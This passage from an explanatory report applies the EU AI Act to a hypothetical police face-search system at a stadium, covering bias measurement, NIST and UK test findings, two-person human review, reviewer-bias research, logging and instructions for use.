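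- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its processing records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The stadium provider could probably meet the first condition. Artificial faces cannot show how dark skin appears under the stadium's floodlights. NIST uses country of birth as a substitute for ethnicity, which works badly in a city where people of many origins were born locally.

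The fourth condition makes it hard to send labelled photos to the supplier or an outside laboratory. It would be safer for the provider to run the supplier's software on its own computers. The provider could label the photos by asking volunteers to state their own ethnicity, and replace the volunteers' names with codes.

Under Recital 9 of the European Union's amendment, providers should be able to use this legal basis while they prepare for the high-risk duties, without waiting until December 2027. The amendment also extends this basis to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, without obliging them to search for bias. The police could therefore use it, if strictly necessary, to check whether their choice of searches burdens one group. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for the strict necessity test to remain and for the scope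 to be clearly limited. The final text applies that test to both providers and deployers.

### Measuring the difference

NIST explains that ISO/IEC 19795-10, the 2024 standard on how biometric performance varies between groups, requires two summary measures. Both are calculated from each group's error rate at the same threshold.

The first is the maximum over the geometric mean. For n groups, the tester multiplies the n error rates and takes the nth root, then divides the worst group's rate by the result:

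maximum over geometric mean = highest rate ÷ (rate 1 × rate 2 × … × rate n)^(1/n)

In the stadium example, the geometric mean is √(0.1% × 2.3%), or about 0.48%, so the ratio is 2.3 ÷ 0.48, or about 4.8, compared with 1 if the rates were equal.

The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It runs from 0, for equal rates, to 1. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, adapted it to biometrics with a correction for small numbers of groups:

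Gini coefficient = n ÷ (n − 1) × (sum of the differences between all ordered pairs of rates) ÷ (2 × n² × average rate)

With two groups, this is simply the difference between the rates divided by their sum. The stadium's result is 2.2 ÷ 2.4, or 0.92.

Howard and colleagues developed their measure after testing two earlier ones on the error rates of 126 algorithms and finding both hard to interpret. One of these, the Fairness Discrepancy Rate, subtracts the largest differences between groups from 1, so a score of 1 means perfect fairness. For the stadium's false positives, with equal misses and equal weight for both kinds of error, it would give 0.99 despite the 23-fold gap, because both rates are small. Ratios cannot be calculated if a group has no errors, and the maximum over the geometric mean has the same weakness. A provider should therefore always publish the rates beside any summary.

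Equality between groups should also not be the only aim. If the larger group's rate rose to 2.3%, both measures would show equality, but the police would have about 113 false matches a season instead of 25.

Definitions of fairness can also conflict. Suppose two groups have the same false positive rate of 0.5% and the same false negative rate of 5%, but 90 of the 100 searches for enrolled people concern the larger group. About 81% of the matches in that group would be correct, compared with 68% in the smaller one. Matches can therefore be less reliable in one group even when error rates are equal. The provider should state which kind of equality it has tested and tell officers that reliability may differ between groups.

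### Who bears a false match

When a search of recordings produces a false match, the person harmed is usually someone enrolled in the reference database who resembles the unknown person in the recording. Most false matches occur between people of the same sex and of similar age and origin, so the composition of the database affects the result.

NIST gives a simplified example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that produce a match, is one in 100,000 for women and one in ten million for men. With 1,000 searches for each sex, the expected number of false positives is about 200 for women and eight for men, so women account for 96% of them despite making up a fifth of the database.

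In the stadium example, if 3,000 of the 20,000 enrolled people belong to the smaller group and false matches stay within each group, the smaller group's 2.3% rate corresponds to one false match in about 130,000 comparisons. The larger group's 0.1% rate corresponds to one in 17 million. The gap between the groups is therefore 23-fold per search but 130-fold per comparison. If the police enrolled another 3,000 people from the smaller group, its false matches would roughly double to about 41 a season, with no change to the software.

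### What NIST has found since 2019

NIST's 2019 study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, covered 189 algorithms, according to Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website. It found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of ten to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than three. With good photos, false positives were most common among people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans.

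The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* objects that large ratios between groups' error rates can describe tiny risks. On US mugshots, only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group. The objection is reasonable for unlocking phones, but NIST answers that a search multiplies the risk. The association mentions a false match rate of 0.025% for Black men with one algorithm. At the same threshold, searches against 3,000 enrolled Black men would produce at least one false match about half the time.

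NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses depend heavily on photography, while false positive rates can differ between groups even when the photos are good. Misses can occur when dark skin is underexposed or a camera is at the wrong height for a tall person. False positive rates differ because an algorithm may give systematically higher scores to strangers from one group, which can happen when the training data contains too few faces from that group. Better cameras will therefore reduce some gaps in misses but may not reduce gaps in false positives.

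The page's one-to-one table of false positives, from March 2025, divides people by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. It uses one threshold for each algorithm, chosen to give an overall false match rate of 0.003%. In NIST's illustration of one algorithm, the false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

NIST's current search test uses 858,000 photos from application offices to search a database of lower-quality border photos of about 350,000 adults. It compares results for men and women from four regions. When the threshold was set to give East European women a false positive rate of 0.2%, one algorithm's rate for East Asian women was roughly 40%, about 200 times as high. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

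These ratios partly reflect the database, which contains over three times as many East Asian as East European women. NIST therefore also divides each rate by the group's number of entries. On that measure, West African women's rate was about four times that of East European women with one algorithm and 60 times with another, so the size of the disparity can depend heavily on which supplier the police choose.

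### The test of Britain's police search

British police use face search much as the stadium force does, though the Act does not apply to them. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) describes about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. In December 2025 the government published *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software.

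The laboratory used 401 volunteers from film-extras agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people in the database, and without a threshold the software ranked the right person first in all but three. It ran another 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database.

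With a threshold, large differences appeared. The table converts the laboratory's success rates into false negative rates.

| Group | False positives at 0.80 | False positives at 0.85 | False negatives at 0.80 | False negatives at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.7% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
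| Black men | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

The overall rate was 2.7%, but the rate for Black people was 5.5%. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men, so a provider that tested ethnicity and sex separately would miss the worst result. At the same threshold, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

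The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the software finds an enrolled person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's figures, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so false positives would probably be much more common than in the table at the same threshold.

The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain because only 60 of the volunteers were Black women. Their 9.9% rate has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%, but even 5% is far above the rate for white people.

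Under one of the laboratory's criteria, a system is equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At 0.85, Black women still had a rate of 1.2% and white people had a rate of zero, but the laboratory judged the observed differences too small to assess as significant. This criterion calls for caution because a provider could improve its chances of a good result by testing fewer people. It is safer to set a maximum error rate for every group and recruit enough people in each to show that the system stays below it.

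The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) applied the same test to the planned replacement. The replacement made no errors at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981 on its own scale, so there were no differences between groups. At a lower threshold, where the overall false positive rate was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, but the difference was not statistically significant.

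This is strong evidence that the new software is better, but weaker evidence that the problem has gone, because the laboratory used the same photos to identify the perfect range and to report perfect results. The photos were also mostly sharp and frontal, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas a face from the far stand might have ten.

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before the report came out. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it disappointing that no one had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

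### Better data, a higher threshold or several thresholds

Better training data are the most attractive remedy because they can reduce false matches without increasing misses. NIST reports that some developers have addressed the differences between groups since 2019. The police may not need a new supplier. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* found that Cognitec had since reduced false matches for the group with the most errors. A buyer can also compare algorithms on both accuracy and equality, as Howard and colleagues propose, and discard any that another beats on both.

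The stadium force cannot retrain the network, but it can raise the threshold. NIST advises setting it for the group with the highest false positive rate. Lowering the smaller group's rate from 2.3% to 0.5% would cut its false positives by more than three quarters. If the larger group's rate fell in proportion, the season's false matches would drop from about 25 to five, four or five of them in the smaller group.

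The gap would still be 23-fold, and neither summary measure would change. But about 16 fewer people in the smaller group would be falsely suspected, which seems more important than the ratio. The National Physical Laboratory similarly observed that a higher threshold increased the relative imbalance but reduced false positives for every group.

Raising the match threshold causes more misses, and miss rates can also differ between groups. At a threshold of 0.90, the old British software produced no false positives, but it missed 13% of Black people and 2% of Asian people. In a police search, a miss usually spares the person in the picture and disadvantages the victim of the crime. Police may also resist a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully argued for keeping the biased system after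 complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

In theory, a separate threshold for each group would keep false positives equal with fewer extra misses. But a system usually has no information about which group the person in a picture belongs to. Software that estimated their ethnicity would make its own mistakes, and the Act restricts systems that infer race from biometric data. The police could instead use the recorded ethnicity of the enrolled candidates, since most false matches are between people in the same group. They would then need that information for every search, indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with the duty in Article 4a to delete it once the bias is corrected. They would also be treating individuals differently because of their ethnicity, which needs a justification under discrimination law. For the stadium, one strict threshold combined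 with a better algorithm is easier to defend.

### Would equal error rates make the searches fair?

A system could have identical error rates for every group and still be unfair. If officers searched for supporters from one neighbourhood whenever someone threw a flare, but ignored flares from the main stand, that neighbourhood's residents would bear most of the false matches and most of the correct ones. Better software would only make the selective policing more effective.

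The British test supports part of this objection. The National Physical Laboratory calculated which groups the top false candidates would come from at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these candidates were Black women. When the searches followed the pattern of arrests, the share fell to 9%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of people to search for can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm.

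The algorithm still mattered in that second calculation. Based on the arrest numbers the laboratory used, Asian men made up about 7% of the people searched for but 27% of the false candidates, while White men made up 69% of the searches and 29% of the false candidates. Even if every search had been justified, innocent people in some groups would have faced a much greater risk of being wrongly returned as candidates than those in others.

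Equal error rates are worth pursuing because a higher rate of false matches doesn't protect a heavily policed group from surveillance, but mainly puts more of its innocent members under suspicion. However, equal error rates cannot justify a search the police should not have made. The stadium force therefore has to examine its choice of searches separately, for example by comparing how often it searches after similar incidents in different stands.

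## Human oversight and the two-person check

With a false positive rate of 0.5%, the stadium system returns about 25 false matches a season, and only the officers who compare the faces can stop them from leading to investigations. Article 14 of the Act regulates this comparison and, for remote biometric identification, requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt the police.

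### What the overseer must be able to do

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build measures into the software, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the stadium example, the provider builds in a screen that hides candidates' names, and the police force limits how long an officer reviews faces without a break.

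Article 14 lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Ability | How the stadium system could provide it |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | Officers learn both error rates, and a sudden run of empty candidate lists triggers a check |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, known as automation bias | Training shows officers the test faces they themselves got wrong |
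| Interpret the output correctly | The screen reminds officers that a similarity score is not a probability |
| Disregard or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | Rejecting a candidate takes no more clicks than accepting one |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | One button halts all searches and keeps unconfirmed matches out of case files |

ALTAI covers similar ground. Pratesi and Siebert's *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online reference entry, counts 19 questions on this requirement. Besides training and a safe way to stop the system, these cover the risk that users rely on it too much. The organisation also states which models of oversight it uses:

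- Human in the loop: a person can intervene in every decision. At the stadium, an officer examines each candidate.
- Human on the loop: people intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. A supervisor might check every month how many candidates each officer accepts.
- Human in command: someone oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its effects on society, and decides when to use it. A senior officer might rule out searches for thrown flares.

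The stadium force needs all three. An officer comparing one pair of faces cannot tell whether most false matches involve one group. A supervisor can see that pattern in monthly totals, but too late to help someone who is wrongly matched today.

### Two people before any action

Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not take any action or decision based on a remote identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule covers arrests, and read literally, it also forbids officers to visit the person's employer or look up their address after only one confirmation.

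*Recital 73*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the two-person check by the serious consequences an incorrect match can have for the person. The two people doing the check may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The check should not cause unnecessary delay, and it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically.

Neither text specifies whether "separately" means that the second person must not know the first person's answer. An officer would arguably comply even if they saw that a sergeant had confirmed a match, glanced at the faces and clicked the same button.

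The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, and the recital justifies the exception only by their "specificities". The exception depends on a law, so a police force cannot exempt itself. It is unclear whether that law has to mention the two-person rule or whether a statute allowing one officer to confirm a match is enough. Article 14 does not require states to report that they use the exception, so a provider has to check the police, border and asylum law of every country where it sells. A sensible provider would build the two-person check into every copy and let deployers switch it off only where they can name the law that permits this.

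Even then, only the second reviewer becomes optional. The rest of Article 14 still applies, as does any requirement for court authorisation.

The two-person rule would be hard to call disproportionate for the stadium. The system returns about 120 matches a season, 95 of them correct. If a review takes ten minutes, a second reviewer adds 20 hours of work a year for the force. The argument that the rule is disproportionate is stronger for a border post with thousands of matches a day, or for a search for a missing child at three in the morning, although the recital would allow an on-call reviewer from another force.

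### One false match or five

Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. A single reviewer lets through five of the 25. With two reviewers, the calculation is:

false matches accepted by both = 25 × share the first accepts × share of those that the second also accepts

If the reviewers decide independently, the result is 25 × 0.2 × 0.2, or one. If the second always accepts the first's decision, the result is 25 × 0.2 × 1, or five, the same as with a single reviewer.

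Reviewers also reject correct matches. The table assumes that each of them rejects 10% of the 95.

| Arrangement | False matches accepted (of 25) | Correct matches rejected (of 95) | Share of accepted matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5 | about 10 | 94% |
| Two, and the second follows the first | 5 | about 10 | 94% |
| Two independent reviewers who must agree | 1 | about 18 | 99% |
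| Two independent reviewers, and a third settles disagreements | about 3 | about 3 | 97% |

The last arrangement seems compatible with Article 14(5), since two people still confirm every match. It spares fewer innocent people than strictly requiring the first two people to agree, but it loses far fewer correct leads. A police force might use it only for serious assaults.

Full independence is hard to achieve even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because people tend to make mistakes on the same faces. Suppose five of the 25 false matches are close lookalikes that each reviewer accepts 80% of the time, and the other 20 are easy cases that each accepts 5% of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 20% of the false matches on average, but two reviewers working separately would both accept about three of them, instead of the one expected if their errors were independent.

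In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) had three groups of people rate the same 160 pairs of faces. Only 16 of the pairs showed different people, but the groups' average ratings of those pairs correlated at about 0.9, so a pair that looked like the same person to one group usually did to the others.

### How well people compare faces

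An error rate of 20% is realistic when people match strangers' faces. Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites error rates of up to 20% with high-quality photos in even lighting. In White, Kemp and colleagues' *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (2014), Australian passport officers compared photos with the people standing in front of them. They accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else and did no better than students.

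Candidate lists are harder, because the software has picked out the most similar strangers from a large database. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this with real passport photos in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Participants saw one photo and the eight most similar faces from a database of over a million, and had 18 seconds to pick the same person or decide that nobody matched. The person appeared in half of the lists.

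| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review such lists in their daily work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff averaged eight years in the job, but experience made no difference to accuracy. The examiners did better because they picked the wrong person less often, though they overlooked the right person about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for a police force, because a wrong pick puts an innocent person under suspicion.

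The study had only seven examiners, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and White and colleagues could not tell whether it came from training, feedback or natural ability. Training alone is a doubtful explanation. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 12 studies in which the training given to ordinary reviewers produced no overall improvement.

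The stadium officers have some advantages over the passport staff, since they can take their time and the threshold removes most strangers from the list. But they work with frames from a moving crowd. If each officer accepted half of the false matches, two officers working fully independently would still both accept about six of the 25.

### How a verdict sways the next person

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how much people follow an earlier verdict. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of the same person and half of different people. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, supposedly from a computer or another person, that called the pair "same" or "different". The labels were unrelated to whether the faces matched.

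Volunteers accepted 19% of the pairs that showed different people when there was no label, 25% when the label was "same" and 17% when it was "different". More volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's, yet labels from either source swayed them equally. A "same" label lowered the degree of similarity they needed to accept a match, but the labels did not make them worse at telling faces apart.

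Curley and colleagues found a similar effect with video. Their 195 participants watched short clips of a man in a corridor, then learned what a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had supposedly decided. When they then saw a photo of a different man, they wrongly accepted him as the man in the clip about 25% of the time after hearing "match" and 17% after hearing "no match". Participants who were better at recognising faces were no less swayed, although only one of them qualified as a super-recogniser.

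On these figures, the second reviewer does much more than repeat the first reviewer's decision. At Howard and colleagues' rates, two reviewers would let through 0.9 of the 25 false matches if the second did not know the first's decision, and 1.2 if the second knew that the first had accepted. But the volunteers had no relationship with the source of the label and nothing to lose by disagreeing. A constable reviewing a superior's match has a working relationship with that superior and something to lose, so the number for a police force could be much closer to five.

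The software's verdict has a similar influence. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. The participants answered, saw the verdict of a system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, so they would have done better by copying the system every time. But when the system was wrong, seeing its verdict made them less accurate. Participants switched to the wrong answer in a third of these cases when they had been guessing, compared with 7% when they had been certain.

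A reviewer can therefore make a good system worse by overturning its correct decisions, and still miss its mistakes. The participants were untrained and could not look at the faces again, which probably made both problems worse. The software may also influence reviewers more when faces are hard to see. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect for people in face masks, and it may well apply to supporters in scarves.

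### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. The police requested a facial recognition search using a still from a surveillance video, and the software returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. A state police analyst passed the match on as a lead, with a warning that it did not justify an arrest. A detective then put the photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams.

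In January 2020 the police arrested Williams at home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the city agreed to pay $300,000 and to stop arresting people based only on a face search or a line-up that follows one.

At least two people had looked at the match before the arrest. The contractor would probably not have met the Act's standard of competence and training, but a trained second reviewer might have made the same mistake. The software had chosen Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so asking people to compare him with the same blurred image added little evidence. The stadium force should require evidence unrelated to the face, such as a ticket record or a phone location, before it arrests anyone.

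### Designing the review

The experiments suggest that the first officer's verdict should be hidden from the second. Leaving it off the screen is not enough, because if the second officer receives only candidates that the first has accepted, every review request reveals the verdict. The software should therefore mix in some rejected candidates, in random order, and omit the first officer's name.

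Officers checking a match should also not see who the candidates are. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 148 people three innocent candidates, randomly describing one as having a record of similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time, and one as having a military past. Of those who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate with the criminal record, 26% the one said to have been in prison, and 23% the one with the military past. The stadium database consists of people already known to the police, so an officer who could open their records would be exposed to this bias in every search.

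It is harder to decide how to show similarity scores. In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Higher scores made participants see a face as more similar, but they picked all three about equally often. The researchers recommend hiding scores and shuffling the list, at least until the reviewer has recorded an answer.

Mueller and colleagues' results complicate this advice. In their experiments, people who saw only the software's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" became more inclined to answer "match" than people who saw a score. The scores showed which verdicts were borderline. In the stadium system, every candidate above the threshold is implicitly a "match", so the verdict would still be visible if the scores were hidden.

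Showing the score only after the officer has committed to an answer is probably the best compromise. The officer could then change the answer, with both versions and the reason on record. However, this does not remove the bias completely. In Mueller and colleagues' study, participants also answered before they saw each verdict, but a long run of "match" verdicts still influenced their first answers to later pairs. Revealing scores at the end of a batch would be safer.

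A shorter candidate list also reduces errors. If an officer has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any given stranger, the chance of accepting at least one is 5% for a single candidate and 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, for ten. This assumes the decisions are independent, which exaggerates the effect for an officer who can choose only one person. A cap of about three candidates still seems reasonable for the stadium, provided that the accuracy test uses the same cap, because the enrolled person may rank fourth and be left off the list.

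Finally, the software should plant known non-matches among the real candidates. Stewart and Kukucka suggest using similar-looking people who died before the incident. If an officer accepts one, the software can reveal the mistake before anyone acts on it. Plants may also keep officers alert by making non-matches more common. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which people missed about half of the mismatches when a tenth of the pairs were mismatched, but only a quarter when half were. Better software could therefore cause reviewers to miss a larger share of false matches, because they would rarely see one.

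The force can use the results to choose its reviewers. In White and colleagues' 2015 experiment, the passport staff and examiners scored from 20% to 85% correct, a much wider range than years of service could explain. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a selection test with two versions, each built around 80 passport application photos, so a force can retest officers on different faces.

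### Testing oversight for compliance

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check whether a system meets Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist of items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers have had training. Or researchers can run an experiment to test whether overseers notice and override wrong outputs.

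Checklists take little effort, but an organisation can satisfy every item and still have reviewers who accept half of the false matches. Experiments measure how well reviewers actually perform, but they need time and expertise, their results may not apply in other settings, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

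For a face search, the experiment should not wait for an unclear checklist. Whether two reviewers catch false matches has a right answer, unlike many questions about fairness, and the test is fairly simple:

1. The provider runs about 20,000 searches with stored images of people who are not in the database. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, this produces about 100 false matches of the kind officers will see.
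2. It mixes them with about 380 correct matches, the same proportion as in a normal season.
3. Two trained officers review all the pairs on the real screen over several weeks, under normal working conditions.
4. The provider counts how many false matches each officer accepts and how many both accept.

If each officer accepts 20 of the 100 and both accept the same four, their errors look independent. If both accept the same 12, they would wrongly confirm matches for about three innocent people a season. The provider should set the limit beforehand, as Article 9 requires for other tests. It should also allow for chance, because even a result of four out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, or two people a season. Testing several pairs of officers would show whether the result depends on who is on duty.

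### Who answers for a confirmed mistake

Pratesi and Siebert report a criticism that Article 14 gives little detail on what overseers are responsible for. Overseers could argue that the article is not addressed to them and blame the designers. In a police force, it seems at least as likely that the overseeing officer would be blamed. Once the log shows that an officer confirmed an identification, the provider can say that its software only made a suggestion, and the force can say that the officer made the decision.

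The experiments are a good reason to reject this defence. If the provider's own test showed that trained officers accept 20% of false matches on this screen, those errors are a predictable result of the design. An officer who looked carefully and was fooled by a lookalike has done no worse than a typical colleague. Blaming that officer would leave the screen, the list and the threshold unchanged for the next officer.

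Individual officers can still bear some blame if they defeat the check by confirming matches without opening the images or by asking a colleague what the first verdict was. The force is responsible if it gives reviewers two minutes for a task that the provider tested with ten minutes allowed, and the provider is responsible if it never tested the task with people. The force and the provider should set out this division of responsibility in their contract before the first search.

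The force should use officers' results on planted faces to decide who reviews and who needs more practice, but keep those results out of disciplinary files. If officers feared being disciplined over their results, they could protect themselves by rejecting every difficult face, including those of people who did commit an assault.

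## Logs, instructions and information for people affected

Finding out who was at fault for a wrong match requires reconstructing the search. Officers should know how often the system is wrong before they use it, and the person they suspect needs to learn that a search took place. ALTAI groups these needs under transparency, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI divides into traceability, explainability and communication. The Act covers them in several articles, depending on who needs the information.

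| Audience | What they need | Closest ALTAI topic | Main articles of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | A record from which they can reconstruct a search | Traceability | 12, 19 and 26(6) |
| Deployers | Instructions that tell them how far to trust a result | Explainability, and communication about the system's limits | 13 |
| People affected | Notice of the search and an explanation of its consequences | Explainability and communication | 26(11) and 86 |

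The match is weakest for the people affected, because ALTAI's communication questions mainly concern users. Borg and colleagues judged that these questions did not apply to their braking system because it does not communicate directly with the driver. A spectator has even less contact with a police search system, so a team that interpreted the questions the same way could skip them and tell the public nothing. The stadium team should answer them for anyone whose face or record the software might process.

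### One complete log entry

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) sets a minimum:

- the start and end of each use, with date and time
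- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data, if the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result under the two-person rule.

This is too little for an audit, because it leaves out the officers' decisions, the software version and the threshold. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), lists common log fields that fill most of these gaps, including the model version, its settings and its outputs. Its sample record for face recognition also includes the camera and the purpose of the search. The sample comes from an employee attendance system, which is probably not remote identification.

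The invented log entry below records a match that two officers accepted but that later turned out to be wrong. The first four rows are the legal minimum.

| Field | Entry | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time of use | 13 March 2028, 09:14:05 to 09:14:09 | Was this a search of old recordings or practically a live one? |
| Database | Stadium database, version 212, 20,000 records | Was this man enrolled on that day, and should he have been? |
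| Input | Frame from camera 14, 11 March 2028, 16:47:08, with the image | Was the face clear enough, and was it near the incident? |
| Verified by | Officers 2271 and 3108 | Did two trained people check the match? |
| Reason | Assault in block 14 at 16:42, case 417; search requested by officer 1946 | Did the search concern a specific offence? |
| Software | Version 4.2, threshold 0.74 | Can an auditor repeat the search? |
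| Candidates | Record 08817 (score 0.81), record 15302 (score 0.75) | Whom else did the software return? |
| Verdicts | Both officers accepted 08817 and rejected 15302, at 09:31 and 11:02; neither saw the other's answer | Were the two checks separate? |
| Outcome, added later | 24 March: ruled out, at work during the match. 27 March: lead removed from all files | Was the match right, and did the force correct its files? |

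The database needs a version number because its name stays the same when someone adds or deletes records. Article 12 does not define a "use", which could be a single search or a whole session. Logging each search is safer, since a three-hour session might contain one search or fifty. It is also unclear whether the fourth item applies where national law exempts the police from the two-person rule, but the log should name the single reviewer either way.

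A log is poor evidence if the people it concerns can edit it. Buscemi and colleagues therefore recommend checking that logs are tamper-evident. A common technique is to calculate a short digital fingerprint from each entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes officer 3108's verdict, the stored fingerprints for that entry and all later ones no longer match. A skilled intruder could recalculate the whole chain, so the force should send the latest fingerprint to an outside body every day. An auditor can test the arrangement by altering one entry in a copy of the log.

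### How long to keep a log full of faces

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) sets out the provider's duty, and Article 26(6) sets out the deployer's. If the stadium software runs only on police computers, the force will hold the logs and the supplier may have none.

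The Act sets no maximum storage period for logs, but data protection law still requires the force to store as little personal data as possible, for no longer than necessary. In *Using an AI system in production*, the French data protection authority (CNIL) suggests asking whether the logs can explain a particular past decision, whether the storage period is justified, and whether the logs contain only the categories of data needed for that explanation.

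Article 12(3) requires the stadium system to log the input images that led to a match, about 120 a season. If the force also kept the images from the other 4,880 searches, it would accumulate the faces of people who are almost all outside its database. But without those images, an auditor cannot look for missed matches or notice that officers searched for a whole row of protesters and got no matches.

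A reasonable compromise is to log the camera, the time and the reason for every unsuccessful search, but not the image. An auditor could then retrieve the frame until the force deletes the recording, and could still see from the log afterwards how often officers searched and for which incidents.

Six months may be enough for unsuccessful searches and for matches that officers rejected. It is too short for the match in the sample entry, because a prosecution or a complaint can take years. The force should keep such entries until the case and any appeal or claim for compensation have ended. It can store images separately and include only their hashes in the chain, so that it can delete an image without breaking the chain. Nobody should be able to search the log by face, because that would make it a second reference database.

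### What "99% accurate" leaves out

The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It does not require the software to explain itself. The provider has to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", with at least:

- its own name and contact details
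- the intended purpose, and risks from both proper use and foreseeable misuse
- the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, and the circumstances that could change it
- when appropriate, performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data
- the oversight measures, and any features that help deployers interpret or explain results
- changes planned in advance, necessary hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance
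- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

The phrase "when appropriate" gives the provider some discretion over whether to report results by group. But error rates in face recognition can differ so much between groups that a provider of a police search system could hardly justify leaving those results out.

A provider could truthfully advertise the stadium system, with its 25 false matches and five misses a season, as "99% accurate". The same claim would be true of a system with 50 misses and no false matches, or one with 50 false matches and no misses.

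A usable statement, again with invented results, might read:

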